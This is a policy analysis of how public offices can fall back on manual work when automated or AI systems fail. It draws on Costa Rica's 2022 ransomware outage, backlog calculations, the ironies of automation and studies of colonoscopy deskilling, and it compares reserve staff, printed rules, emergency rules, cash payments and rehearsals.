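Tax collection held up best. The government told people to pay at their banks and postponed taxes due between March and May until the end of June or July. It introduced a new payment portal on 13 June, 56 days after the ministry shut down the old one. In the meantime, officials could not properly check who had paid the right amount.

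Customs offices fared worse. They fell back on a manual procedure from 2008, which exporters found cumbersome, Q Costa Rica reports. The government gave priority to exports, and importers' non-perishable goods sat in the ports for 20 to 25 days. The customs system reopened on 24 June, after 67 days, and users then had to follow special rules for moving off the temporary system, according to EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022).

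The ministry also could no longer update the payroll, so it paid salaries from earlier lists. Teachers and other education staff whose hours or posts had changed received the wrong amount. The education ministry estimated that this affected 16,000 of its workers, 3,000 of whom received nothing. Some protested in the streets, and the Costa Rican government agreed to pay what it owed and recover any overpayments later. A government could also repeat the last payment if its benefits system failed, but people whose entitlements had changed would likewise receive the wrong amount.

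Staff at the health service printed paper forms that the service had discontinued. By 6 June it had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, about 7% of the total, according to Q Costa Rica. The service had a separate digital record system for emergencies, but had to shut that down too for safety. The backup could cover a failure of the main system alone, but not an attack on the network they shared.

### What the attack cost

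Moody's cites local media reports that businesses in international trade were losing about $38 million a day. Over the 67 days without the customs system, those losses would total roughly $2.5 billion, or nearly 4% of the country's annual output. A loss of that size should have been visible in the national figures, but Moody's kept its forecast of 4% growth for the year. Much of the $38 million was probably trade that companies completed later, so the delay still cost them money, but less than the reported figure.

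Costa Rica also met its budget targets by a comfortable margin, according to the IMF's *Third Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2022). It had outside help, including technical assistance from the United States, Spain and Israel, and an IMF loan programme that was already in place.

Conti first offered to unlock the systems for $10 million, about a quarter of what businesses were reportedly losing each day. When the government refused to pay, the group doubled its demand and urged people to overthrow the government. The government was able to hold out partly because taxes still came in through the banks and goods still crossed the border, though slowly. Manual fallback gave it time to rebuild its systems without the attackers' key.

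### How fast a backlog grows

How long an office can rely on a manual fallback depends on how many cases its officials can handle. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 applications a day, and the office has 100 officials who can each decide 25 a day by hand. If the system fails, they can decide 2,500 a day, provided they drop their other work, such as appeals. The backlog then grows by 7,500 applications a day.

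The US controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. After the same length of time, 135,000 applications would be waiting. If the office could then handle 2,000 more a day than it received, it would need about 68 days to clear them.

The 68 days are how long the office would have a backlog, not how long any applicant would wait. If the office always took the oldest application first, the longest wait would be about two weeks. Another failure during the 68 days would add to the existing queue.

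Two weeks is still too long for somebody who cannot pay the rent. If a fifth of the applications are urgent, officials would receive 2,000 urgent ones each day and could decide all of them, plus 500 others. The longest wait for the other applicants would rise from two weeks to about 17 days, a small increase that would let officials decide every urgent case on time.

Someone has to pick out the urgent cases first. Deciding 2,000 cases takes 80 of the 100 officials, which leaves 20 to sort 10,000 new applications. In an eight-hour day, they would have just under a minute for each. It would be easier to ask applicants on the form whether they have enough money for food and rent, and to check only those who answer no.

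EY reports that Costa Rica's tax authority allowed itself longer deadlines if its staff could not handle the backlog once its systems were back. This protected officials from missing legal deadlines, but taxpayers had to wait longer for answers.

A state with AI could also catch up by renting more computing power, an option a paper office lacks. If it could double the system's output to 20,000 applications a day, it would clear the backlog of 135,000 in two weeks. That would work only if the other parts of the service, such as payments and human review, could also handle twice their normal load.

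### Bainbridge's ironies

The example assumes that officials can still decide 25 cases a day after years of leaving them to the AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of industrial plants and aircraft are likely to lose the skills they need once their work is automated. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then expect those people to take over when the automation fails. By then something unusual has gone wrong, so the task is harder than before automation, and the operators have had little practice.

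Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from manual control, but that later generations cannot be expected to have them. An office that automates in 2026 could therefore pass a test of manual work in 2027 and fail the same test in 2037, when most of its staff have never decided an ordinary case. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested, among other remedies, that operators take manual control briefly in every shift.

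Her paper argues from psychology and industrial experience and does not measure how much skill people lose. The best-known measurement of skill loss after using modern AI comes from medicine.

### The colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

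The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

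| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's rate without AI changed significantly after the period with AI. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

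In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill might explain part of this, but so might a change in the patients. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by almost three-quarters. Doctors may also have been more hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and that its adjustments may not have removed all the differences between the two groups of patients.

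If the Polish effect is real, both studies could still be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, officials might recover their skills during a long outage, but for the first few days they would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

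Other evidence is limited. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a Japanese study that found no decline reassuring, though that study lasted three years and the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites only the Polish study as evidence of a decline in doctors' unassisted performance. It concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

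### Skills in an office

Studies of doctors who use AI in colonoscopies may underestimate how much skill officials would lose. These doctors still hold the instrument and examine the bowel themselves, while an official whose office leaves whole decisions to an AI agent gets no practice. But the studies may also overestimate the loss, because officials can look up a rule, while a doctor has only moments to notice a growth.

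Some direct evidence comes from office work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had long relied on software to keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the skill disappearing. This is a single case, but a benefits office could easily miss the same loss, because its daily results would not reveal it.

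A fairly small loss of skill could make the plan in the earlier example fail. The 100 officials need to decide 20 cases each a day to keep up with the 2,000 urgent ones. If they were out of practice and managed only 15, they would fall behind by 500 urgent cases a day, and after 18 days 9,000 people would be waiting. They might also make more mistakes, which the daily count would not show.

### What each option costs and covers

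A government can prepare for manual work in several ways. The costs below are for the office in the example.

| Option | Main cost | Outage it covers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | 600 training days a year | Loss of one office's AI | Other departments may need the same people |
| Regular days without the system | About 7,500 delayed decisions each time | Any outage in which officials can still reach the records | Does not add staff |
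| Printed rules and forms | Reprinting after every change in the law | Loss of power or network | Contain nothing about the applicant |
| Simplified emergency rules | Wrong payments | Long outages and loss of registers | Unsafe for decisions that are hard to undo |
| Cash | Storage, transport and guards | Complete data outage | Staff must know whom to pay |

**Reserve staff.** The office would need 300 more officials to match the AI's output. Employing them permanently would quadruple its staff and remove most of the savings from automation. It could instead train 300 people from other departments for two days a year, which would take 600 working days, the equivalent of fewer than three full-time posts. They would be slower than the regular staff, but if each decided 10 cases a day, the office could handle 5,500 a day, and the backlog after 18 days would be 81,000 instead of 135,000. However,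 their own departments would want them back in a nationwide outage.

If the whole office worked by hand for one day, it would leave 7,500 applications undecided and need about four days to catch up. A less disruptive way to maintain skills is to leave the AI running and have each official spend one day a month deciding ordinary cases before seeing its answers. That would delay nobody, and the 2,500 decisions a month would also serve as a check on the AI's accuracy. But this practice would not test whether the office can work without the system, because officials would still have their usual screens and logins. The office also needs to switch the system off completely from time to time, perhaps twice a year.

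**Printed rules and forms** are cheap and need no electricity, but they go out of date. Costa Rica's customs procedure was 14 years old when officials had to use it. A ministry could print a new edition every time it changes the rules and updates the AI's instructions. It would also need a recent offline list of claimants and payments, which it would have to guard carefully because of the amount of personal information in it.

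Under simplified emergency rules, an official who has to check only identity, address and last month's payment can work much faster. If this doubled the number of cases each official decided to 50 a day, the backlog after 18 days would fall to 90,000, and the officials would have decided another 90,000 cases. If 3% of those decisions led to a wrong payment of €300, the office would pay out €810,000 by mistake and have to try to recover it. That error rate may be acceptable for a month's benefit, but not for a transfer of land. Parliament or the cabinet has to approve such rules in advance, or be able to approve them very quickly, as Ukraine's cabinet did when it suspended legal deadlines in December 2024.

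If the office paid €300 in cash to each of 2,000 urgent applicants a day, it would need €600,000 in notes daily and €10.8 million over 18 days. A state can manage those sums, but someone has to store the money, guard it and take it to places people can reach when bus timetables and card machines aren't working. Keeping cash ready is an expensive precaution against an outage of one office's AI, when bank transfers would still work, but in a complete data outage cash may be the only way to pay people.

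No single option is enough for a severe outage, because each supplies something different: people, skill, instructions, legal authority or a means of payment. Practised officials and a rule for choosing urgent cases would probably be enough for a short failure of the AI alone. A ministry with little money could start with those and printed rules, then add simplified rules before paying for a large reserve.

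### Rehearsing the fallback

A realistic rehearsal follows a case from application to payment. In Estonia, partial tests did not show whether the parts would work together. An office might decide 50 claims on paper and then discover that the only person who can authorise payments needs an online login to do so.

The organisers should also shut off whatever a real failure would disable. The web forms that stood in for South Korea's disease-reporting system needed a working internet connection, and Ukraine's electricity crews needed switches that worked by hand. If an office rehearses with its email and staff directory still running, it is testing a much milder failure than an attack on its network.

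During the exercise, managers can measure how long the first decision takes, how many cases each official decides in a day and how many of those decisions are wrong. Afterwards, staff should enter the paper decisions in the register and count the errors and conflicts. If officials average 15 cases a day when the plan assumes 25, the ministry can train them, simplify the rules or find more people.

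A minister may reasonably hesitate to delay thousands of real applications for a drill. The office can reduce the harm by starting with one regional office, choosing a quiet week, announcing the delay and deciding urgent cases first. But the drill has to include real cases at some point, because invented ones rarely contain the missing papers and contradictory dates that slow officials down.

The office also needs a named person to correct each weakness by a fixed date, and to repeat the part of the exercise that failed. Otherwise, like the Estonian ministry, it may hold exercises without always acting on what they found.
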